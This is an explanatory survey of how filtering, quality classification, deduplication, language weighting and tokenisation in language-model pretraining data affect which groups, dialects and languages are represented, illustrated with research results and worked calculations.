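The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here c is about 72%, because both students usually chose to keep the text. The researchers picked many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. Such cases are probably harder than average, so 88.5% may overstate how much of all flagged text people would keep. A larger and more varied group of readers might also judge differently. Even so,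 with a figure this high, these filters seem to flag a great deal of acceptable text.

The filters also missed harmful text. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. The students' reading suggests that many of these may be false alarms too.

An earlier study, Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), provides the removal rates that the audit lacks. It applied filters to all sentences in its Common Crawl samples that named someone listed in Wikidata. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions of every group.

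Women lost nearly twice as large a share of their mentions as men, but their share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. C4 deletes whole pages, which would remove more. Part of the gap comes from the content the list targets, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. Mentions measure portrayal, so this study cannot show how much of women's own writing the filters removed.

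### What filtering achieves and what it costs

Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered at different thresholds. They measured how often each model produced toxic text, how well it recognised toxic text after further training, and how well it answered unrelated questions. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered text.

| Filter | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
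|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

This is worth a small loss of ability. The classifier also looks more efficient than the list, because at a threshold of 0.7 it reduced toxic output almost as much while removing two-thirds as much text. But the comparison favours the classifier, since Perspective both filtered the corpus and scored the output.

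Filtering harms a model's performance partly because it leaves less text to train on. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of other sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. A developer with spare pages could therefore avoid some of the harm to performance by replacing what the filter removes.

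Replacing the removed pages does not help with text about or by particular groups unless the new pages cover those groups too. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised their model's loss more on text about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups they tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans.

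The same filter also made output less abusive for speakers of African American English. When the researchers prompted the models with tweets in that dialect, human raters judged 11% of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic, compared with 2% after the strictest filtering. Each setting had only 100 samples, so these figures are imprecise. Still, both sides of the trade-off matter, because a filter can protect a group from abuse while making the model worse at that group's language.

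Automatic toxicity scores can make it hard to see when stricter filtering stops helping. After strong filtering, human raters judged most of the output that Perspective rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. Of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A builder who filtered even more strictly to lower these scores might remove more harmless mentions of gay people without making the output any less abusive.

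Developers can rewrite harmful passages instead of deleting them. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a language model rewrites unsafe web text to explain its risks, producing over 100 billion tokens. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that a corpus rewritten to remove toxicity made models much less toxic and barely affected their performance on other tasks. But rewriting replaces the original writers' words with a model's. In the BabyLM experiment, rewriting reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model added its own biases.

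### When toxic text makes correction easier

Filtering is less clearly useful when models also go through post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

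| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A written instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Without correction, the model trained on both C4 and 4chan was much more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic. Steering changes a model's internal activity as it generates text. Researchers find a direction in that activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and shift the activity away from the toxic side.

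The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to keep them in, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. For each concept, the researchers define entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other concept's:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j other than i

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. In a toy model, entanglement fell when a rare pattern became more common in the training data. Less overlap should let a correction remove toxicity without damaging other abilities. Results from the larger models fit this, since simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan data.

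Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10% 4chan data and rose again beyond that. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but harmed the 4chan model's general prediction more than the other model's. The models were small and trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, so the best proportion could be quite different for a current model. Releasing a base model trained on 4chan data without post-training also gives users the more toxic version.

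The experiment undermines the assumption that a cleaner corpus always gives a safer assistant. It does not show that 4chan posts give a voice to the people they insult, since hostile posts portray a group without adding its members' own words. For builders concerned with representation, the experiment mainly strengthens the case for cautious filtering. If post-training can handle some toxic text, there is less reason to delete thousands of harmless pages to catch it.

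### Checking a filter before using it

A builder can measure these losses before deleting anything by sampling from all the pages that reach the filter. A sample of only flagged pages would have the same problem as the 2026 audit. For each page, the builder records the filter's decision, the site, and any groups that the page mentions or whose dialect it uses. If a classifier assigns the groups, people need to check some of its labels, especially for small groups. Random sampling will find few pages from these groups, so the builder should sample them separately.

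The next step is to compare removal rates. If the filter removes a share p₁ of n₁ pages from one group and p₂ of n₂ pages from another, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With removal rates of 6% and 4% and 2,000 pages per group, the interval runs from 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 pages per group, it runs from −2.3 to 6.3 points, which includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. The formula assumes that pages are independent, which may not be true if many come from the same sites. In that case, the builder can draw whole sites at random with replacement, recalculate the difference, repeat this 1,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

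A higher removal rate does not by itself prove that a filter is unfair, because one group's name may appear more often in pornographic spam. People therefore have to read the removed pages, preferably at least two readers who know the group or dialect and see the whole page. If a filter removes 6% of the first group's pages and 4% of the second's, and the readers would have kept half of the first group's removed pages and a quarter of the second's, the needless losses are 3% and 1%. The first group's needless loss is three times the second's, although its removal rate is only one and a half times as high. Reading a sample of the pages that passed shows what the filter misses.

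A builder who uses a word list should also count which terms cause the removals. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the five most common matches for C4's list included "dick", which is also a man's name, and those for Hatebase included "married to".

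## Selecting pages by a quality classifier

Even after pornography and abuse are removed, a web crawl contains plenty of text that is useless for training, such as cookie notices, product codes and copied search results. Builders remove some of it with fixed rules, for example about repeated lines. Many then train a classifier to score pages for quality and keep only the highest-scoring ones, often a tenth or less of the total. The classifier learns what "good" means from examples or grades, so whoever supplies them affects whose writing is kept.

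### From good examples to a score

To make such a filter, a builder picks a set of texts to count as good and takes a sample of ordinary web pages for contrast. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. It then gives every page in the crawl a score from 0 to 1, and the builder keeps the pages above a threshold. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain that a perfect classifier, trained on equal amounts of both, would give a page x the score

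s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x))

where g(x) is the probability of such a page among the good examples and w(x) its probability on the web. The score therefore depends on how much more common a kind of text is in the good set than on the web. Suppose that one web page in 1,000 is in a certain dialect, but only one good example in 10,000 is. If dialect were the only clue, these pages would score 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.001), or 0.09. The builder may never have thought about dialect at all.

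For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and the pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text. It sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page still had a small chance of being kept. Filtering and removing duplicates left about 1.3% of the crawl by size.

DCLM, an open corpus from 2024, instead takes its examples from answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and from a collection of synthetic questions and answers for training assistants. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, say that DCLM keeps about 1% of Common Crawl. When they ran its filters on a sample, 2.1% of the text remained. Rules about language, repetition and common words first cut the sample to 13%, and the classifier and deduplication together kept about a sixth of that.

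### Language models as graders

The builders of FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, had a language model grade pages instead of choosing good examples themselves. Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running Llama 3 on billions of pages would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller classifier to predict its grades. The filter usually keeps pages that score at least 3. In the samples that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined, only 8% to 10% of FineWeb's text passed, even though other filters had already cleaned it.

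Later filters mix the two methods. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a classifier whose good examples include pages that models graded highly, real teaching materials and textbook-style text written by models. For Hindi, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that a model graded 320,000 documents for educational usefulness and toxicity. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests classifiers for several languages, including at settings that keep 10% or 20% of the text.

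Developers cannot simply reuse the English classifier for other languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier did much worse on Portuguese than on English. The team trained its own classifiers on separate questions about education, science and toxicity, because models graded inconsistently when the question was about "quality" in general.

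Style also affects a page's educational grade. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, keeping the same information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages went from rejection to acceptance, a large share given that only about a tenth of the text normally passes. The model may also have removed clutter or changed some content, so style might not account for the whole rise.

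Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had students grade 100 pages using the same instructions as the model. The students' grades were 0.77 points lower than the model's on average. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after restyling, so the gap on typical pages could be smaller.

### Whose school newspapers score well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and tested it on American school newspapers. They scored 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 at 1,410 high schools, and matched each school's location with census data. School newspapers suit this test because the genre stays roughly the same while the writers' circumstances vary.

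For 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average score changes with each circumstance when the others stay fixed.

| Difference between schools | Change in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 points more adults with a university degree | +0.6 |
| House prices twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private school | +1.5 |

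Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely rural county where 15% of adults have degrees. Another, with four times as many students, is in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and houses cost four times as much. The expected gap between the two schools is 6.9 + 2.7 + 2.0 + 1.2, or 12.8 points.

Even so, these circumstances explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject matters more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison between schools does not control for subject, so some of the gap may arise because students at large urban schools write more about national politics, though the filter would still remove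 more of what rural students write about.

Gururangan and colleagues found little agreement between the filter's scores and other standards of quality. News from unreliable outlets scored about as high as news from reliable ones. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the question a candidate had to answer predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

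### Ten filters on ten million websites

School newspapers are a narrow genre, but *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. It extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English, on one other page from each site.

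To compare classifiers with different scales, they simulated a strict filter that keeps the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes the bottom 10%. If occupation made no difference, every figure in this table would be about 10%.

| Good examples for the classifier | Kept most often by the strict filter | Removed most often by the lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links, as for GPT-3 | News correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
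| Reddit links only | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia only | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

The classifiers largely sort pages by subject. A home inspector's page may well be an advertisement, which a dataset builder would be glad to remove, but the classifiers probably remove quilters' pages because Wikipedia rarely cites anything like them. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

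The researchers expected organisations, which can afford editors, to do better than individuals, but nearly all the filters removed more of organisations' pages than of individuals', even on the same subject. Also unexpectedly, a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

CLD2, one of the filters for English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mix languages, for instance by giving the same information in English and Chinese. Others are entirely in English but contain names of people, places or products that the classifier misidentifies as another language. Pages from Asia scored lowest on all four language filters even after Lucy and colleagues allowed for subject and length. Their sample probably understates the disparity, because it includes only pages that one of these classifiers had already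 rated as more likely English than not.

### African American English in open corpora

More than 30 million people speak African American English, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The dialect has its own consistent grammar, in which "he be working" means he works regularly. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues measured the dialect's share of 12 open corpora with the same tweet-based classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4.

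| Corpus | Documents in African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirty-third of the share in FineWeb, the corpus its builders started from. DCLM's builders first applied rules that imitate RefinedWeb's, then their classifier, and the share in DCLM is about a twelfth of the share in RefinedWeb.

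However, much of the text behind these figures does not read as African American English. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 documents that the dialect classifier had flagged, and found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence. The proportion was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the wrongly flagged documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. An educational filter would remove such lists in any dialect, so the 33-fold drop probably exaggerates the loss of genuine writing.

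More text would not necessarily improve the portrayal either. The readers thought 51% of the C4 documents that contained features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. At least 12% of all flagged C4 documents overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages in African American English and in the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English pages lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, so training a filter on formal reference text does not always make it penalise the dialect. The comparison did not match pages by subject, and the African American English pages were about a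 third shorter. Length could explain part of the gap, since Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues both found that longer texts tend to score higher.

Deas and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 filters rated transcripts of ordinary conversation above tweets and lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, and the researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

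### How a small gap in scores becomes a large gap in survival

The number of pages each group loses depends on the threshold, so differences in average scores are not enough to determine it. Suppose that two groups' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves), each with a standard deviation of 10, and that the mean is 50 for group A and 47 for group B. The curves overlap so much that a random page from B scores higher than a random page from A 42% of the time.

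A page from B passes a threshold T if it scores more than (T − 47)/10 standard deviations above B's mean. At T = 62.8, which 10% of A's pages pass, the cutoff is 1.58 standard deviations, and 5.7% of B's pages pass, which is the area under the bell curve beyond that point. The last column applies if B wrote 10% of the pages before filtering.

| Threshold | A's pages kept | B's pages kept | B's survival relative to A's | B's share afterwards |
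|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2 | 90% | 83.7% | 93% | 9.4% |
| 50.0 | 50% | 38.2% | 76% | 7.8% |
| 62.8 | 10% | 5.7% | 57% | 5.9% |
| 73.3 | 1% | 0.43% | 43% | 4.6% |

The same three-point gap reduces group B's share very little when the filter removes only the lowest-scoring pages, but cuts it by more than half when the filter keeps only the highest-scoring 1%. Under a strict threshold, only pages in the upper tail of the score distribution pass, and there a small shift in scores greatly changes how many do.

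Real scores need not follow a bell curve, and the spread matters as much as the mean. If B's standard deviation were 12 instead of 10, then 1.4% of its pages would pass the strictest threshold, compared with 1% of A's, even though B's average is lower. A builder therefore has to compare the share of each group's pages that passes the actual threshold.

By the same arithmetic, the FineWeb-Edu result would require a gap in means of about 1.4 standard deviations, because the filter keeps 8% of pages overall and cut the group's share to a thirty-third. A gap that large is further reason to think the flagged pages include a lot of lyrics and keyword lists.

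### Do the benchmarks share the filter's idea of quality?

The case for these filters is that they produce better models for the same amount of computing. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models of the same size on 21 billion tokens each. Across 12 standard tests, the model trained on pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier graded 4 or 5 averaged 11.8 points out of 100, and the one trained on pages graded 0 or 1 averaged 8.8. The model trained on DCLM averaged 13.8. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as they kept a smaller share of pages.

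But a filter for educational text naturally selects pages that resemble school science questions. Nait Saada and colleagues got the highest ARC-Easy scores when they used ARC-Easy itself as the set of good examples. With most other sets, very strict filtering made the model worse at predicting the good examples themselves, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. They conclude that such filtering mainly aligns the corpus with the benchmarks.

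They also tested whether training on better text helps a model predict worse text. In most cases, models trained on text with less scrambled word order predicted scrambled documents better. They found no such pattern when a quality classifier ranked the pages. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model trained on textbook prose will handle informal writing better than one trained on informal writing.

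The benefit of filtering also shrinks as training compute increases. Mohri and colleagues compared a sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text produced the worst models when compute was scarce and the best when it was plentiful, even though the researchers measured loss on three cleaned or synthetic corpora, including FineWeb-Edu. The reversal is partly because the filtered versions were small and had to be repeated many times during training.

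Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the whole of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would overtake text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules once training used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, from 2025, so builders still have good reason to filter. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists other cases in which familiar signs of quality failed to predict usefulness. In some experiments, pages chosen for their similarity to a reference corpus were no more useful than random pages.

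The gains on benchmarks are still worth having, because speakers of African American English also benefit from an assistant that answers science questions correctly. But the benchmarks are unlikely to contain any African American English, as Deas and colleagues point out, so a builder can remove nearly all of it from the training data without any test score falling. A better check would be to train models at several filter thresholds and compare their loss on each group's writing, as Welbl and colleagues did for toxicity filters. None of the three audits of quality filters involved training a model, so they show what text the filters remove but not how much worse the resulting models are for the people who wrote it.

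### When models rewrite the pages

Builders can use a language model to rewrite low-scoring pages, as some do with harmful ones. Niklaus and colleagues built FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, by having a small model turn FineWeb pages into tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and question-and-answer lists. Mixed with original pages, the tables raised the average benchmark score to 17.2, compared with 13.8 for DCLM.

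Rewriting can bring rejected pages back into the corpus. In an earlier experiment, Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-graded training set with tutorials made from pages graded 0 or 1, and the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. This restores some coverage of those pages' subjects but not their writers' wording.

Other projects use models to rewrite pages in different styles. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes Portuguese pages that a model rewrote in four styles, one of them modelled on Wikipedia. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that 84 billion tokens of low-graded text were rewritten as textbooks, children's textbooks and blogs for a German model. The rewritten text had 73 billion tokens, and the paper says the rewriting probably left out colloquial content.

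The evidence on whether rewriting erases dialect is indirect, because Niklaus and colleagues tested their data only on standard English benchmarks. The closest experiment is *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026), which had five small models edit emails, posts and news articles containing Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Told to make the text more professional and grammatical, the models removed 53% of the regional expressions. For example, "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task".

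| Kind of expression | Example | Share erased |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "prepone" | 37.1% |

The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 10% per text, is much lower, perhaps because it counts texts with no listed expression as having lost nothing. An instruction to preserve regional expressions reduced the average loss by only 29%. Asking for professional English also encourages standardisation, as do many instructions for rewriting training data, including one to use the formal English of Wikipedia.

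Models also lean towards standard English without being asked to. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a test in which six models chose between two continuations of a real tweet that began "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

These results make it very likely that rewriting pages as textbooks or encyclopedia articles removes most of their dialect. The effect on a whole corpus depends on the mix of original and rewritten text. If a builder rewrites half the text and the model erases 53% of the regional expressions in that half, the corpus loses about a quarter of them. Rewriting pages as tables or mathematics problems would presumably remove more, since those formats leave little room for anyone's way of speaking.

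If builders try to reverse the process by having a model write in the dialect, the result may be a caricature. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT, asked to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English, exaggerated the dialect's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. Models that convert text between African American and mainstream English routinely fail to keep its meaning and tone, according to research cited in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026).

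### Making a filter less one-sided

The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using these classifiers mainly to remove bad text rather than to find a tiny excellent subset. In the example of groups A and B, keeping the top half of A's pages instead of the top 1% raises B's retention rate from 43% to 76% of A's. A developer with little computing power would probably get lower benchmark scores as a result.

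Builders can also rank pages within categories and keep the same share of each, such as the top 10%, so that a quilter's blog is compared with other craft blogs rather than with the BBC. Categories based on subject or type of site are easier to assign than dialects, which classifiers label poorly, and they address the largest source of differences in the audits. Within a category, though, the classifier can still give pages lower scores for their dialect.

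Changing the good examples addresses that directly. In the earlier calculation, pages in the dialect scored 0.09 because the dialect was ten times rarer among the good examples than on the web. Adding well-written dialect text to the good examples until the dialect's share matched its share of the web would raise the score to 0.5. Transcribed interviews and local newspapers are possible sources, and a few thousand documents may be enough, because they are only used to train the classifier. People who know the dialect should choose the documents, since automatic selection could fill the good set with song lyrics and advertising slogans.

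## Dividing training among languages

After filtering, developers decide how often to train the model on each remaining page. Deduplication reduces several copies of a page to one. Sampling weights then repeat some pages many times, usually those in languages with little text. The tokeniser also affects how training is divided, because developers measure a training run in tokens, and the same content takes far more tokens in some languages than in others.

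### Accidental and deliberate copies

Web crawls contain many copies of the same text, such as agency news stories, product descriptions and Bible chapters. Software finds exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each page. To find near-copies, it splits each page into overlapping runs of words, for example five words long, and divides the number of runs that two pages share by the number that occur in either. If the result exceeds a threshold such as 0.8, the software drops one of the pages.

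Deduplication changes how much of the training data comes from each group of writers. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 community newsletters, each on one site, and 1,000 press releases, each on nine sites. The newsletters make up 10% of the pages before deduplication and 50% afterwards.

Copies can also make training less effective. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared training runs with equal amounts of unique and repeated text. Models predicted new text worse when the repeats came from a small part of the corpus. Accidental copies tend to follow this pattern because a few popular pages account for many of them. A builder who wants to repeat text therefore does better to remove the copies before repeating the whole collection evenly.

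### Setting each language's share

The usual rule for dividing a training run among languages is

share of language i = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α

where n is a language's number of tokens and α is a power between 0 and 1. At α = 1, each language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares. This is the same operation as the temperature setting in text generation, with α equal to 1/t. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, used a temperature of 3.3, or an α of about 0.3, as several earlier multilingual projects had done.

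Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of English, 10 billion of Hindi and 0.1 billion of Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. The training run will use 1,000 billion tokens.

| α | English | Hindi | Yoruba | Passes over the Hindi text | Passes over the Yoruba text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 3.8% | 0.15% | 4 | 15 |
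| 0.3 | 76% | 19% | 4.8% | 19 | 480 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 | 3,333 |

The number of passes over a language's text is the number of training tokens allotted to that language divided by the number of tokens of text available. At α = 0.3, Yoruba is allotted 48 billion training tokens but has only 0.1 billion tokens of text, so the model trains on every page about 480 times. About a quarter of the English text is never used at the same α.

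Some upweighting of small languages clearly helps. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. It made by far the most errors in small languages when its developers kept the languages' natural shares of the data, and equal shares worked best for those languages. Speech recognition differs from predicting text, though, and a language model could memorise the few pages it has in those languages.

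### How often a model can usefully reread a page

For several years, developers relied on a rule of thumb from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). When a developer repeats an entire corpus, the first few passes are almost as useful as the same amount of new text, and the gains fade quickly after about 16 passes.

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text more directly. If a model reads U unique tokens several times, for a total of D, and ends with the same loss as a model that read E fresh tokens once, then the average value of a repeated token is

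(E − U) / (D − U)

For example, if one billion tokens read four times work as well as 3.4 billion fresh ones, the three repeat passes replace 2.4 billion fresh tokens, so each repeated token is worth 0.8 of a fresh one. In the experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of a repeated token fell to one half after about five passes when the run had 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300. The best number of passes over a billion tokens fell as models grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at 2 billion.

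These limits apply when all the text repeats. In a multilingual run, text in the small languages repeats while the model keeps getting new English pages. Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this case at Apple in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), with more than 2,000 training runs mixing limited amounts of German, French or Swahili with plentiful English. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose to between 15 and 20, because the fresh English delayed memorisation. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) finds that adding English to scarce Arabic text improves a model more than searching for better training settings does.

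The result may not hold for large models. Sedova and colleagues' largest model had 805 million parameters, and their larger models started to overfit after fewer passes. In *EstLLM* (2026), which continued training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Estonian, repeating the Estonian text brought no benefit beyond the first pass. That model had already finished pretraining, which could also explain the difference.

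Either way, 480 passes is far too many. Sedova and colleagues use a formula in which r passes over a text are worth

1 + k(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))

passes over fresh text, where k controls how fast the value of repetition fades. With a made-up k of 10, 15 passes are worth 8.5 and 480 passes are worth 11. The extra 465 passes add the equivalent of two and a half, and even this is too generous, because the loss on the scarce language eventually rises.

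A method called UniMax avoids the problem by capping the number of passes over each language's text and dividing the rest of the run as evenly as possible. With a cap of 15, Yoruba would get 0.15% of the run in the example, Hindi 15% and English 85%. For a language as small as Yoruba in the example, the amount of text limits its share of the run, and no choice of α can usefully raise that limit.

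Strict quality filters lower this ceiling further. Sedova and colleagues compared two English collections, one with the top 1% of pages by a quality classifier's score and one with the top 10%, mixing each with ordinary web text. The stricter collection had only 26 million tokens, so it was repeated more often during training. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the stricter collection and 2.33 with the broader one. Such a strict filter is a poor choice for a language that already has few pages, though it may suit English.

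### Why the same sentence costs more tokens

Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, use the text "she_shakes_shoes" to show how a tokeniser builds its vocabulary. The tokeniser first joins "s" and "h", then "_" and "sh", then "e" and "s". If nearly all of its training text is English, nearly all of the joins produce common English sequences, and the vocabulary fills up while words in other languages are still split into pieces.

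Tokenisation also puts some writing systems at a disadvantage. Many tokenisers build tokens by joining bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a Hindi or Amharic character takes three, so the tokeniser needs two joins to form one character. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but its letters often carry marks for tone and vowel quality, and "ẹ́" takes five bytes.

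The standard measure of the result is the number of tokens in a text in one language divided by the number in its English version. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) calculated this ratio from professional translations of 123 news documents, using the tokenisers of models widely used in 2026.

| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
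| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Newer tokenisers have helped some languages much more than others. Churchill and Skiena found that the ratio for Hindi fell from 7.5 with GPT-3's tokeniser to 1.6 with GPT-4o's. For Shan, a language of Myanmar with far fewer speakers, it fell from 19 to 8.

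Estimates of how many tokens Yoruba needs relative to English vary widely, even with the same OpenAI tokeniser. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports a ratio of 3.14 for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports 2.37 for 120 machine-translated pieces of programming help. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports only 1.85, but it compares tokens per word, which gives too low a figure if Yoruba needs more words than English to say the same thing. The same method can give too high a figure for Amharic, which packs a lot into each word. Somide's ratio for Amharic is 7.4, while Churchill and Skiena's comparison of whole sentences from the same collection gives 5.9.

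### What speakers pay

Most companies charge per token. The extra cost is small for one person but can be large for a business. At GPT-4o's prices, Roy and colleagues put it at 18 cents per thousand short pieces of Yoruba text. Somide estimates that a hypothetical service handling a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and a 1,000-word answer, would cost $183,000 a year in English and $339,000 in Yoruba. With the token ratios from Roy and colleagues and from Câmara, the Yoruba bill would be between $433,000 and $574,000.

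Speakers also get slower answers, and a model can take in less of their text at once. By Roy and colleagues' ratio, a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens can hold only as much Yoruba as would fit in 54,000 tokens of English, so a long conversation reaches the limit sooner.

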